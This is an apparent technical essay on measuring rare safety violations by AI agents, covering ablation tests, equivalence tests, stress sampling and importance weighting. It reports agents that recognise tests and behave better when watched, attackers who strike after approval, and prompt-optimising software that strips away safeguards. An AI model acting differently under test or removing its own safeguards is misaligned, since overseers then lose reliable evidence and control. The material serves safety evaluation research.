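| With the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Without the rule | 50 | 500 |

Removing only the gate makes no difference. Removing only the rule adds one deletion in 20,000 rollouts, and a tester would need about 60,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A developer who ran both ablations on a few thousand rollouts would probably find nothing in either, and might remove both constraints. The agent would then delete files in one of every 2,000 rollouts. A joint ablation, which removes both constraints at once, shows the full effect.

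In a simulated set of apps, So and colleagues measured such overlaps. The agent kept notes with login details, and in some tasks a note contained another user's working password. Four written safeguards protected against its use. One labelled each note with its owner's name, and another was an instruction to use only details that matched those of the person making the request. The researchers tested all 16 combinations. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of these two safeguards alone kept the misuse rate at or below 5%.

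Removing a safeguard caused new misuse in only 1.6% of rollouts when the remaining safeguards still kept misuse at or below 5%, and in 42.2% when they did not. A check of four tasks would detect an increase of 1.6 percentage points only about 6% of the time. The researchers therefore also measure what they call the margin, the smallest number of removals that pushes misuse above 5%. For the full set of four safeguards, the margin was two.

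They then simulated an agent that improves its own prompt. In each of eight rounds, the software proposed deleting one safeguard and kept the deletion if the agent solved more of 40 tasks without that safeguard. About one task in ten contained another user's password. In five of six runs, the final prompt's misuse rate was above 5%, and in four of those five, no safeguard was left. Under three versions of the acceptance rule, the software accepted 32 deletions that left the agent protected, and the agent committed no new misuse in the 114 password tasks used to judge them. Each deletion looked harmless because the remaining safeguards still protected the agent, but the software removed those in later rounds.

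Overlap also depends on the model. In one run, the software rejected any deletion that caused visible new misuse in its batch, but accepted three other deletions. The resulting prompt led to misuse in 2.5% of rollouts with DeepSeek and 57.5% with the weaker Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner labels. Across prompts from several runs, it misused passwords in 89 of 200 rollouts without the labels, 9 of 40 with the labels alone, and 2 of 200 with the labels and at least one other safeguard. It solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so few developers would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, prompts from the looser acceptance rules caused only 2.5 percentage points more misuse than prompts from a stricter rule.

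Testing every combination of k constraints takes 2^k configurations, or 1,024 for ten constraints. A tester can instead start by removing all the rules and gates at once, on a disposable machine. If the agent then reaches enough trigger states without a violation, it behaves well without them. If violations appear, the tester can restore each rule or gate by itself to see which ones are sufficient. A trained-in prohibition stays in place throughout, so the agent may still have one constraint left.

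A developer who plans to remove only one constraint can use a less demanding check that So and colleagues tested. Their software accepted a deletion only if misuse stayed at or below 5% when it then removed each remaining safeguard in turn. The agent kept its protection in all six runs with this rule and solved as many ordinary tasks as before.

### Showing that two rates are close enough

Medical researchers have long mistaken a non-significant difference for no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, even though a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were necessary. With 100 patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the investigators considered important. The investigators concluded that the treatments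 were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Several inconclusive studies can show a clear effect when their data are combined. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five showed a significant benefit, but all 24 combined showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. The same could happen with the invented agent. Ten tests with 1,000 rollouts per arm would contain five deletions in total on average, all in the arms without the rule. A significant result requires at least five deletions, which hardly any single test would reach but the combined data often would.

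Showing that two rates are practically the same requires an equivalence test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers (2026)* describes how to run one. Before the test, you state the largest difference that you would still call "the same". You then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In a common version, the two one-sided tests procedure, you try to reject both the hypothesis that the difference is at least +Δ and the hypothesis that it is at most −Δ, where Δ is the margin. With a 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

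A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the same models' safety benchmark results inside different kinds of agent software. It used a margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference the researchers thought might affect a decision to deploy. Overall, one kind of software had a small but statistically significant effect within that margin. Only four of the 12 separate comparisons showed equivalence.

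A margin of 2 percentage points would be too wide for the invented agent, because it is 40 times the rule's ablation effect. The top row of the table from Ying and colleagues would also pass the test with this margin, since two arms with 0 violations in 300 rollouts each give a 90% interval for the difference of about −0.9 to +0.9 percentage points. The test would correctly show that the constraints made no important difference in those rollouts, but the same constraints lowered the violation rate by 45.7 points in rollouts with a forbidden action.

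A developer who wants to remove a constraint usually needs only a non-inferiority test, which checks whether removal raises the violation rate by more than a chosen margin. The increase can't exceed the violation rate without the constraint, because the rate with it can't be below zero. For a margin of one in 10,000, about 30,000 rollouts without the constraint are enough if none has a violation, and the tester doesn't need to run any with the constraint. The margin should be smaller when a violation does more harm.

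The tester can instead set a margin for d and test only in trigger states. The 59 clean trigger states above would show that removing the rule raises the violation rate in such states by less than 5 percentage points. Collecting them from ordinary rollouts would take about 59,000 runs, but the conclusion would still apply if trigger states of the same kind became more common.

Including rollouts that could not have shown a difference can make an equivalence test look more precise than it is. *CoVeR (2026)* studies when an agent that searches for information should call a separate verifier. On one of its datasets the verifier never fired, so every measured difference was exactly zero. The study excluded such data from its main equivalence tests under a rule fixed in advance. A secondary analysis included the dataset, and the paper acknowledges that this narrowed the interval. Combining thousands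 of rollouts without trigger states with a few that have them narrows a safety test's interval in the same way.

Some researchers choose the margin after seeing the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection (2026)* reports the tightest margin its results support and argues that this avoids an arbitrary choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift (2026)* also calculates margins this way but notes that these margins only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence. It calls the result of one of its replications inconclusive because the margin was so wide. A developer can publish such a margin but still has to say whether an effect of that size would be acceptable.

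Small permitted increases can also add up. If a developer removes ten constraints one at a time, testing each removal against the set left by the previous one, and each passes with a margin of one in 10,000, the total increase could be as high as one in 1,000. If the developer tested all ten removals against the original set, overlaps between the constraints could make the total much larger.

### Does good ordinary behaviour carry over?

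One could object that the two agents at the start are artificial. A model that follows instructions and respects other people's files in thousands of ordinary rollouts has probably learned a general habit, and it would be strange if it lost that habit when the disk was full. On this view, an agent with d = 1 was always improbable.

That may be right about many agents, but it rests on the tester's prior, and an ablation without trigger states adds no support for it. Support has to come from observations of other agents in both ordinary situations and trigger states.

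The results of Ying and colleagues give little reason to trust agents to behave well without the constraint. In the ten further task areas, the agents respected every constraint that was in view, even when a forbidden action was available. Without the constraints, the same models committed violations in 62% of rollouts, so their good behaviour depended on information that the ablation removed. This is weaker evidence about prohibitions that a sensible agent would follow unprompted, because some of the study's constraints, such as waiting for a particular person's approval, were impossible to guess.

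The experiment does support a narrower version of the objection, that behaviour in some trigger states predicts behaviour in others. When a forbidden action was available and the constraints were omitted, the five models ranked almost the same by violation rate in the first six task areas as in the ten new ones. Only the two models with the lowest rates changed places. A tester can therefore learn something about rare trigger states from common ones of a similar kind.

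The same trigger state can lead to different behaviour at different points in a rollout. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents (2026)* compared models after 0 to 20 earlier steps. At the start, the models' internal states were in a region associated with unsafe actions, and with more steps these states moved towards a region associated with safe ones. An agent that behaves well when the disk fills up late in a long task might therefore behave worse if the disk is full from the beginning.

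### What a very large clean sample can settle

If the test tasks closely match deployment, a large enough sample with no violations can show that removing the constraint would rarely cause one under current conditions. After 30,000 rollouts without the constraint and with no violations, a developer can be confident that the violation rate is below one in 10,000 rollouts. This holds whether the constraint is rarely triggered or the agent behaves well without it. If a violation would do little harm, the developer may not need to know more than this.

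If t is 0.001, about 30 rollouts in a sample of this size would reach a trigger state. If all 30 were clean, the upper bound on d would be about 10%. But if trigger states later became 100 times as common, the upper bound on the ablation effect would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

Applying a test result to deployment also requires assuming that the test situations match those in deployment, and running more test rollouts can't replace that assumption. Kaur gives an extreme example in which all the harm occurs in situations that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of deployment. In that case, a clean test result puts no useful limit on the harm rate in deployment. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the requests within the test sets were more than three times as similar to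 one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the sets represent real attacks.

### Trigger rates that change after the test

Trigger rates can change because people use the agent differently or because the agent accumulates information. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave the same stream of harmless emails to agents with and without lasting memory, and the agents with memory produced more unsafe responses. The study presents this as a check on realism and doesn't claim to have identified the cause, but the result suggests that a test on a fresh agent may not reflect how the same agent behaves months later.

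An attacker can change the trigger rate much faster. Someone who can place files on the invented agent's machine could fill the disk and plant an old cache before every rollout, raising the trigger rate from 0.001 to 1. Without its rule, the agent would then delete files in half of all rollouts. If the attacker waits until the test is over, the test results have the same distribution as they would without an attacker.

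Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, turns this into a formula. The attacker waits until the developer approves the system, can tell when that happens, and keeps access to it afterwards. The expected number of additional violations is then at least

H × (v − p₀) × (1 − γ)

where H is the number of unmonitored rollouts after approval, v is the violation rate under attack, p₀ is the rate without an attack, and 1 − γ is the minimum probability that the test approves a system that nobody is attacking. Suppose a test approves the invented agent without its rule 95% of the time. Over the next 1,000 rollouts, the attacker could cause about 1,000 × 0.4995 × 0.95 ≈ 475 additional deletions. Without an attack, one would expect at most one. The number of test rollouts doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer test with the same approval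 probability would give no more protection.

Singh tested the idea with simulated banking tasks and an agent running GPT-4.1 mini. After each of 48 test periods, all of which ended in approval, the agent faced the same four tasks with and without attacks. It committed violations in 96 of 192 tasks with attacks and in none of 191 without. A newer model might resist more of these attacks, which would make v smaller, but the formula would still apply.

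The attacker may not need to see the approval. In another experiment, a language model playing the attacker received only an unreliable signal of whether testing was still going on. Its average estimate of the probability that testing had ended was 0.07 during the test and 0.74 afterwards. With this signal, it caused 2.07 violations per eight unmonitored tasks, compared with 1.41 when the signal was random. Some runs had no clear outcome, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the interval for the difference includes zero.

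Monitoring after approval limits the damage. Singh's monitor counted violations and permanently stopped the agent once there were too many. It reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and current count. Much of the reduction came from stopping early, since the agent carried out only about 12 of the 24 tasks on average. The violation rate per completed task fell from 50% to about 31%.

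## Testing more often in the situations that trigger the constraint

A tester can set up a test machine with a full disk to see the invented agent delete something, instead of waiting for a disk to fill up. Without the rule, the agent then deletes the old cache half the time, so five rollouts have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of including at least one deletion. It takes about 6,930 ordinary rollouts to reach the same chance.

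Stress sampling means testing an agent in the states that trigger the constraint far more often than they occur in deployment. It suits the invented agent because its environment makes violations rare. If an agent's own choices make violations rare, the tester has to change how the agent samples those choices instead.

Estimating how often the agent would delete files in deployment without its rule takes four steps:

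1. List the trigger states, using deployment logs, the wording of the rule and reports of incidents.
2. Build scenarios that reach each kind of trigger state.
3. Run the agent in these scenarios without the constraint, and also with it.
4. Weight the results by how common each kind of trigger state is in deployment.

### Listing trigger states and building scenarios

The tester can read the rule to see which actions it forbids, then ask when each would be useful. For example, deleting something outside the project folder can free disk space, remove an older version of a library that conflicts with a new one, or clear a lock file that a crashed program left behind. The tester can count how often each situation occurs in the logs. Incident reports can add situations the tester would not have thought of.

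A language model can extend the list. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeAudit, a system that prompts a model to write sequences of tool calls that a real user might set off and to work out how each could go wrong. An agent can go wrong when looking something up, acting on what it found, or checking the result. A coding agent, for example, might search for "the cache", find two folders and pick one without asking. It might also delete a path it noted before the user moved new files there, or delete the originals without checking that a backup succeeded. SafeAudit then turns each sequence into concrete tests with different users, including some who have told the agent not to ask for confirmation.

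Building each scenario as a template with adjustable parts is better than using one fixed situation. For a full disk, the parts could be the name and age of the cache, the space still free, and the step at which the disk fills up. Small details can matter a great deal. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on school maths problems with about 100,000 versions of each template. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who wrote the problem once, with a different fraction, would probably have missed this weakness.

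### Weighting the results

Let x be a test case, which consists of a task and the state of the machine. Let P(x) be its probability in deployment, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the probability that the agent commits a violation in it without the constraint. The violation rate in deployment without the constraint is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all cases. An unweighted average of the test results instead estimates the sum of Q(x) × f(x), which is far too high if the test consists mostly of trigger states.

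To correct this, the tester multiplies each result by its importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x):

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if rollout i contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of each term is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x) × f(x)

Q cancels out, so the estimate is correct on average for any mix of test cases, as long as every case that occurs in deployment and can lead to a violation has some chance of being tested. If Q(x) is zero for such a case, the case drops out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

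Suppose half of the invented agent's test rollouts reach a trigger state. A rollout in a trigger state then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other rollout has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Of 200 rollouts without the rule, about 100 reach a trigger state, and about 50 of those contain a deletion. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 200 = 0.0005, which is the true rate.

If the tester draws the cases at random, the number of trigger states in the test varies by chance, which adds noise. A stratified estimate avoids this by fixing the number of rollouts in each group in advance:

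estimate = t × (violation rate in trigger states) + (1 − t) × (violation rate elsewhere)

With exactly 100 rollouts in each group, the relative standard error is 10%, compared with 12% for a random split. Putting all 200 rollouts in trigger states would reduce it to 7% but leave the second term of the formula untested.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the developer has logs of a million rollouts with the rule in place. A script finds 1,000 trigger states of three kinds in these logs. The tester stages 200 rollouts without the rule and divides them among the three kinds in the same proportions as in the logs.

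| Trigger state | Logged rollouts | Staged rollouts without the rule | Deletions | Contribution to the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk and old cache | 600 | 120 | 72 | 0.00036 |
| Conflicting older library | 300 | 60 | 24 | 0.00012 |
| Leftover lock file | 100 | 20 | 4 | 0.00002 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.0005 |

Each kind of trigger state's contribution to the total is its share of the logged rollouts times its deletion rate in the staged rollouts. An unweighted average of the three deletion rates would again make the total too low, because the most common kind of trigger state also has the highest deletion rate.

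The total is the violation rate without the rule. It equals the ablation effect only if the rule prevents every deletion. The logs support that assumption. None of the 1,000 trigger states with the rule in place led to a deletion, so the deletion rate in such states is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence.

The precision of the estimate depends on both sources of data. The 1,000 logged trigger states give the trigger rate a relative standard error of 1/√1,000, or 3.2%. The 200 staged rollouts give the conditional effect a relative standard error of 1/√200, or 7.1%. (This simple form holds because the agent deletes half the time.) For the product of two independent estimates, the squares of the relative errors approximately add up:

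√(0.032² + 0.071²) ≈ 0.077

The ablation effect is therefore 0.0005, with a relative standard error of just under 8% and a 95% interval from about 0.00043 to 0.00058. Getting the same precision from ordinary rollouts without the rule would take about 333,000 rollouts, enough to observe about 167 deletions. The million logged rollouts require no extra test runs if the agent has already done them for its users.

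After a first round, the tester can move rollouts to the kinds of trigger state that contribute most to the uncertainty. In this example, the best division of the 200 rollouts would be 122, 61 and 17, which is close to the division in the table. The gain from moving rollouts would be larger if some common kind of trigger state almost never led to a deletion, because a few rollouts would be enough to estimate its contribution. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes related work on "active testing", which selects test examples unevenly to estimate performance more efficiently.

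### Effective sample size and extreme weights

Testers often describe a weighted sample by its effective sample size. The usual formula needs only the weights:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 200 rollouts with weights of 0.002 and 1.998, this formula gives about 100, which suggests that weighting wasted half of the test. That is correct for estimating a quantity unrelated to trigger states, such as the average length of a rollout. For the deletion rate, however, these 200 rollouts are as precise as about 133,000 ordinary ones. The formula is misleading here because all the large weights belong to rollouts without a deletion, which add nothing to the sum. To judge an estimate of a violation rate, the tester should look at the weights of the rollouts that contain violations. If one of them accounts for most of their total weight, the estimate depends mostly on that rollout.

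Uneven coverage of the trigger states is more dangerous. Suppose that half of the real trigger states arise late in a long task. Late states are slow to stage, so the tester includes them in only 1% of the staged rollouts. Among the trigger states, a late one has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and an early one has a weight of about 0.5. If a sample of 200 rollouts includes two late ones, those two have half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 8.

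If the tester draws the scenarios at random, there is also a 13% chance that none of the 200 is late. All the weights are then equal and the formula gives an effective sample size of 200, although the sample contains no scenarios from half of the real trigger states. The estimated deletion rate would be about half the true one, and neither the standard error nor the weights would reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage in their work on sampling a model's outputs, and warn that an estimate can collapse even though failures have become more frequent in the test.

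Kim and colleagues protect against extreme weights with defensive sampling, which takes a fixed share, λ, of the test cases from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ. With a share of 10%, the proportion of late trigger states in the example would rise from 1% to about 6%, and their weight would fall from 50 to about 8.5. The chance of drawing none of them in 200 rollouts would be close to zero.

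The distribution for the other 90% comes from a search called the cross-entropy method. It runs a batch of test cases, finds the features that the failures have in common, makes those features more likely in the next batch, and repeats this several times. The weighted samples needed up to 156 times fewer test cases than uniform sampling for the same precision, but the reduction varied enormously. It was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where an error meant that the majority of 16 answers was wrong. With a majority of four answers, the reduction for the same model and template was only a factor of 1.06. Majority voting removes most random errors and leaves those that depend on the input, which are the only ones that become more frequent when a tester chooses inputs carefully.

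These savings are also optimistic. The researchers took them from the best settings, after leaving out settings whose confidence intervals contained the true error rate too rarely. They could do this because they knew the error rate from an exhaustive set of model outputs. A tester who is still estimating the rate can't select settings this way.

### When the trigger rate is uncertain

Staged rollouts don't measure how often trigger states occur, so running more of them can't make up for a short log. The table shows the relative standard error of the invented agent's ablation effect for logs of different lengths.

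| Logged rollouts | Trigger states expected | 200 staged rollouts | 20,000 staged rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 12% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 32% |

With only 10,000 logged rollouts, staging 100 times as many trigger states hardly improves the estimate at all.

Errors in recognising trigger states also carry over to the result. A script that misses a fifth of them makes the estimated ablation effect a fifth too low. A script that wrongly flags 0.1% of other rollouts doubles the estimate, unless someone checks the flagged cases. If the rule makes trigger states less common, the rate in a log recorded with the rule in place is too low for an agent without it.

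If the trigger rate is uncertain or likely to change, the tester can report the conditional effect and calculate the ablation effect for several trigger rates. For the invented agent, the ablation effect would be 0.00005 at a trigger rate of 0.0001 and 0.005 at 0.01. Similarly, *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the rate of chatbot violations across a large population of mostly harmless queries, with an adjustable share of queries from attackers.

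### Staged situations and real ones

A staged trigger state can be more or less tempting than the real ones, which biases the estimate. If the tester names the cache "old_cache_safe_to_delete", the agent might delete it in 90% of rollouts, and the estimated effect would be 0.0009. If the cache appears to contain someone's only copy of their photos, the agent might delete it in 10% of rollouts, for an estimate of 0.0001. More rollouts of the same scenario would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

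The tester can check for this without removing the rule. In the logs, the invented agent asks for permission in about 500 of the 1,000 trigger states, so it should ask about 100 times in 200 staged rollouts with the rule. If it asks 180 times, the staged situations are more tempting than the real ones. A comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points. If the difference is large, the tester needs to rebuild the scenarios, though similar rates don't prove that the situations are alike in every way. If the developer has saved states from real rollouts, restarting the agent from them avoids most of this problem.

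An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Suppose the invented agent, without its rule, recognises 60% of the staged situations as tests and never deletes anything in those. The tester would measure a deletion rate of 20% instead of 50% and would underestimate the ablation effect by the same proportion. Kaur points out that repeating such a test has limited value. If a model settles on a strategy once it infers that someone is testing it, everything the tester sees afterwards depends on that strategy, so combining many observations can't tell the tester more about the model's safety than the strategy itself does.

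A positive control doesn't show whether the agent recognised the test. A reference model that doesn't recognise it will still delete the cache, but this only shows that the scenario works on a model that believes it is real. Comparing how often the agent asks for permission in staged and logged trigger states would be more informative, because an agent that recognises the test may also ask less often. It also helps to stage the test on a copy of a developer's actual machine, because a machine with only a project folder and one huge cache looks like a test.

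### Trigger states that nobody listed

The estimate covers only the trigger states on the tester's list. If the tester had forgotten about lock files, the estimate in the worked example would have been 0.00048, only 4% too low. Forgetting about full disks would have made it 0.00014, less than a third of the true effect. The standard error would still have looked small, because it measures only the uncertainty about the situations in the test. Every omission that matters also lowers the estimated violation rate, so the errors from different omissions can't cancel out.

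Stress sampling gives a precise estimate only for the situations on the list. Ordinary rollouts without the rule can reveal unlisted trigger states, but only slowly. Showing that these states contribute less than 0.0005 still takes 5,990 clean ordinary rollouts, as many as without stress sampling.

If one of the 100 ordinary rollouts in the half-and-half test contains a deletion, it has a weight of 1.998 and adds about 0.01 to the estimate. That is 20 times the previous total, but the tester shouldn't dismiss the result as an outlier. The new trigger state could be common, or the tester could have been lucky to find it, so the next step is to add it to the list and search the logs for similar states.

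### How much existing tests leave out

Chen and colleagues used SafeAudit to look for gaps in three published collections of safety tests for agents. From each collection they took four simulated environments, such as an email account or an online shop. They used a language model to turn each existing test into a specific rule that would prevent its unsafe behaviour, and chose a short list of rules that covered the collection. They then generated 500 new tests for each environment, added the rules to the agent's prompt one by one, and dropped every test that the agent now handled safely. They report that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour remained.

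That figure roughly summarizes very different results. Averaged over the 12 environments, the share of new tests that stayed unsafe was 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. Individual results ranged from 5.6% to 78%. In a further comparison over five environments, GPT-5's share ranged from 6.6% to 13.4%. The AI judge that decided which outcomes were unsafe was 91.5% accurate in an earlier evaluation, so its errors could account for a good part of GPT-5's share.

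These percentages are shares of tests that a model wrote to make agents fail. Nobody knows how often those situations occur in deployment, so the percentages don't show what share of real trigger states a tester would overlook. A test can also remain unsafe because the agent ignores a rule that covers it. The researchers therefore also compared the remaining unsafe cases with the original tests by type of mistake, point in the workflow and scenario. In most environments, more than half of these cases had no match among the original tests. This is better evidence that the original tests missed some situations, though it depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as a match.

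Generating more tests helps up to a point. In two environments, the share of unsafe cases that the rules didn't cover rose as the number of tests increased from 10 to 100, and then levelled off. This suggests that the test generator had few new kinds of failure left to find, though a different generator or a real user might still find others.

### Bounding what is still unseen

Deployment logs give a more direct check on the list. Colombi and colleagues prove that when the number of possible kinds of event is unlimited, a useful bound on the unseen kinds cannot depend only on the number of observations. Their bound also uses the average number of kinds per observation. If a million logged rollouts contain 1,000 trigger states, we can use their formula to conclude with 95% confidence that every kind of trigger state absent from the logs occurs less than about once in 120,000 rollouts. Any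 unseen kind would therefore make up less than 1% of all trigger states.

However, many unseen kinds could each be below this limit and still be common together. The Good–Turing estimator, which the paper mentions as a classical tool, estimates the combined rate of all unseen kinds as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 20 kinds of trigger state appear exactly once in the million logged rollouts, the unseen kinds together have an estimated rate of 20 in a million, or 2% of the trigger rate. If hundreds of kinds appear only once, the list is far from complete.

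Both calculations assume that someone would notice a new kind of trigger state in the logs. A script that searches only for full disks, old libraries and lock files will miss any other kind. A human or an AI model has to read at least a sample of the rollouts without a fixed list of triggers to look for, and the calculations then apply only to the rollouts in that sample.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

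*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates rare risks without a list of dangerous situations. It starts with the probability that a single query leads a model to a given harmful behaviour. This probability can be a thousand times higher for one query than for another, even when both have received only harmless answers. The highest probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set grows. The researchers found that it rises in a regular pattern, so they can predict the highest probability in a set much larger than the one they tested.

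The researchers convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest queries, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate how risky the worst of 100,000 will be.

The method was tested on generated requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of query counts, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

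Extrapolation would fail for the invented agent on ordinary tasks. The agent's deletion probability is zero unless a task leads to a trigger state, and a set of 900 tasks has a 41% chance of containing no such task. The ten highest probabilities would then all be zero, leaving no line to extend. A real agent might have a tiny deletion probability on every task, for example because it occasionally mistypes a path. The line would then predict how the risk from such mistakes grows, and could miss the jump in deletion probability when a disk fills up. Extrapolation suits risks that increase gradually from one query to the next, and stress sampling suits those that depend on a recognisable situation.

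A tester could combine the two by staging 900 versions of a full disk, measuring the deletion probability in each, and extrapolating to the worst of 90,000 versions. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model. When they counted any useful harmful answer instead, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each query. For an agent, sampling each of the 900 versions that many times would take at least 90,000 complete rollouts.

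The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. The researchers tested forecasts for query sets up to 1,000 times larger than their samples, but didn't study what happens when users change what they ask for.

### Precedents in engineering

Engineers have long tested safety systems by creating the situations that activate them. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, perhaps once a year or less. Engineers therefore usually express its reliability as the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, and they can measure this with simulated demands. If 4,603 realistic simulated demands produce no failure, the failure probability is below one in 1,000 per demand at 99% confidence. Multiplying that limit by the number of real demands per year gives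 a limit on the number of failures per year, just as multiplying d by t gives the ablation effect. The simulated demands have to resemble real ones for the same reasons that an agent's staged trigger states do.

Importance weighting has already been used to test self-driving cars. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a two-kilometre stretch of motorway with six vehicles. They trained models of human drivers on recorded traffic to represent normal conditions, then used the cross-entropy method to search for starting positions, speeds and driving styles that made near-collisions more likely. In the resulting simulations, other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it were about 20% faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as frequent, and the researchers used importance weights to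 convert the results back to normal traffic.

The benefit was greatest for the rarest events. The most extreme near-collisions occur in roughly one simulation out of 80,000. For these, 100,000 weighted simulations gave a standard error more than a third smaller than 100,000 ordinary ones did. For events about 150 times as common, the standard errors were almost the same.

In the paper's two tables, the weighted estimate was lower than the estimate from ordinary simulations in seven of eight comparisons, twice by about two and a half standard errors. This could still be chance, because the comparisons aren't independent: they reuse the same simulations with different definitions of a dangerous event. But we would also expect this pattern if the search had concentrated on some kinds of accident and neglected others.

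Kim and colleagues, who applied the cross-entropy method to language models, cite a 2021 study by Arief and colleagues that used it to estimate the failure probabilities of physical systems whose inner workings are unknown. Other researchers looked for versions of importance sampling with guarantees, as in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). Without a guarantee, an estimate can be far too low and still look precise, as it did for the tester whose 200 staged rollouts happened to include no late trigger states.

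## Estimating rare failures that come from the agent's own random choices

Staging a full disk makes the invented agent's deletions common, but it doesn't help with an agent that always works on a full disk and rarely deletes anything outside its folder. Suppose a second agent, the cautious agent, reaches a trigger state in every rollout (t = 1) but deletes files in only about one rollout in 2,000 when the rule is missing. Its violation rate is the same as the first agent's, but its violations are rare because it rarely chooses to delete. To see more deletions, a tester has to influence that choice and then correct for the influence.

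Language models produce some outputs very rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from the same 1.6% to only 64%, so a test with one answer per request could not have distinguished the two models.

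An AI judge classified each answer as harmful or harmless. With 10,000 answers per request, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would make the judge wrongly flag at least one answer in 63% of requests. Its actual rate was probably lower, because it flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of those flags were wrong, the rate would be about one in 50,000.

### The probability of a rollout

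A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, given everything earlier in the rollout, and the software draws one at random. The probability that the model p writes exactly the tokens y₁ to y_L is therefore a product:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1))

Now suppose the tester draws rollouts from an altered model q that deletes files more often. A rollout's importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which is also a product:

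w(y) = [p(y₁) / q(y₁)] × [p(y₂ | y₁) / q(y₂ | y₁)] × … × [p(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1)) / q(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1))]

An agent also reads the results of its tool calls. The probabilities of these results cancel out as long as the tools respond to both models in the same way.

Small differences compound quickly in such a product. Suppose the original model chooses between two words at every position with probability 0.5 each, while the altered model picks the first word with probability 0.55. Each use of the first word multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.55 = 0.909, and each use of the second multiplies it by 0.5/0.45 = 1.111. The average weight stays at 1 for any length, but the effective sample size falls by 1% with every word.

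| Tokens per rollout | Median weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 3,660 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.4 |

At 1,000 tokens, most weights are close to zero, and the average depends on a few enormous weights that a test of 10,000 rollouts will probably miss. An agent that makes 22 tool calls of 50 tokens each exceeds that length. The last column uses expected values because the effective sample size can't fall below one in an actual sample, so the usual formula would understate the problem.

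As with staged test cases, only the weights of rollouts with a violation affect the estimated violation rate. Yang and colleagues split the error of the estimate into two parts accordingly. If r is the share of altered rollouts with a violation, n is the number of rollouts, and v is the variance of the weights among the violations divided by their squared mean, then

(relative standard error)² = [(1 − r)/r + v/r] / n

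Suppose the altered version of the cautious agent deletes files in a quarter of its rollouts. If all deletions have the same weight, v is zero and 100 rollouts give a relative standard error of 17%. Matching that precision with ordinary rollouts would take about 65,000 of them. If the standard deviation of the weights is three times their mean, v is 9 and the error rises to 62%. A good altered model therefore makes every kind of violation more likely by about the same factor.

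### Sampling from an altered model

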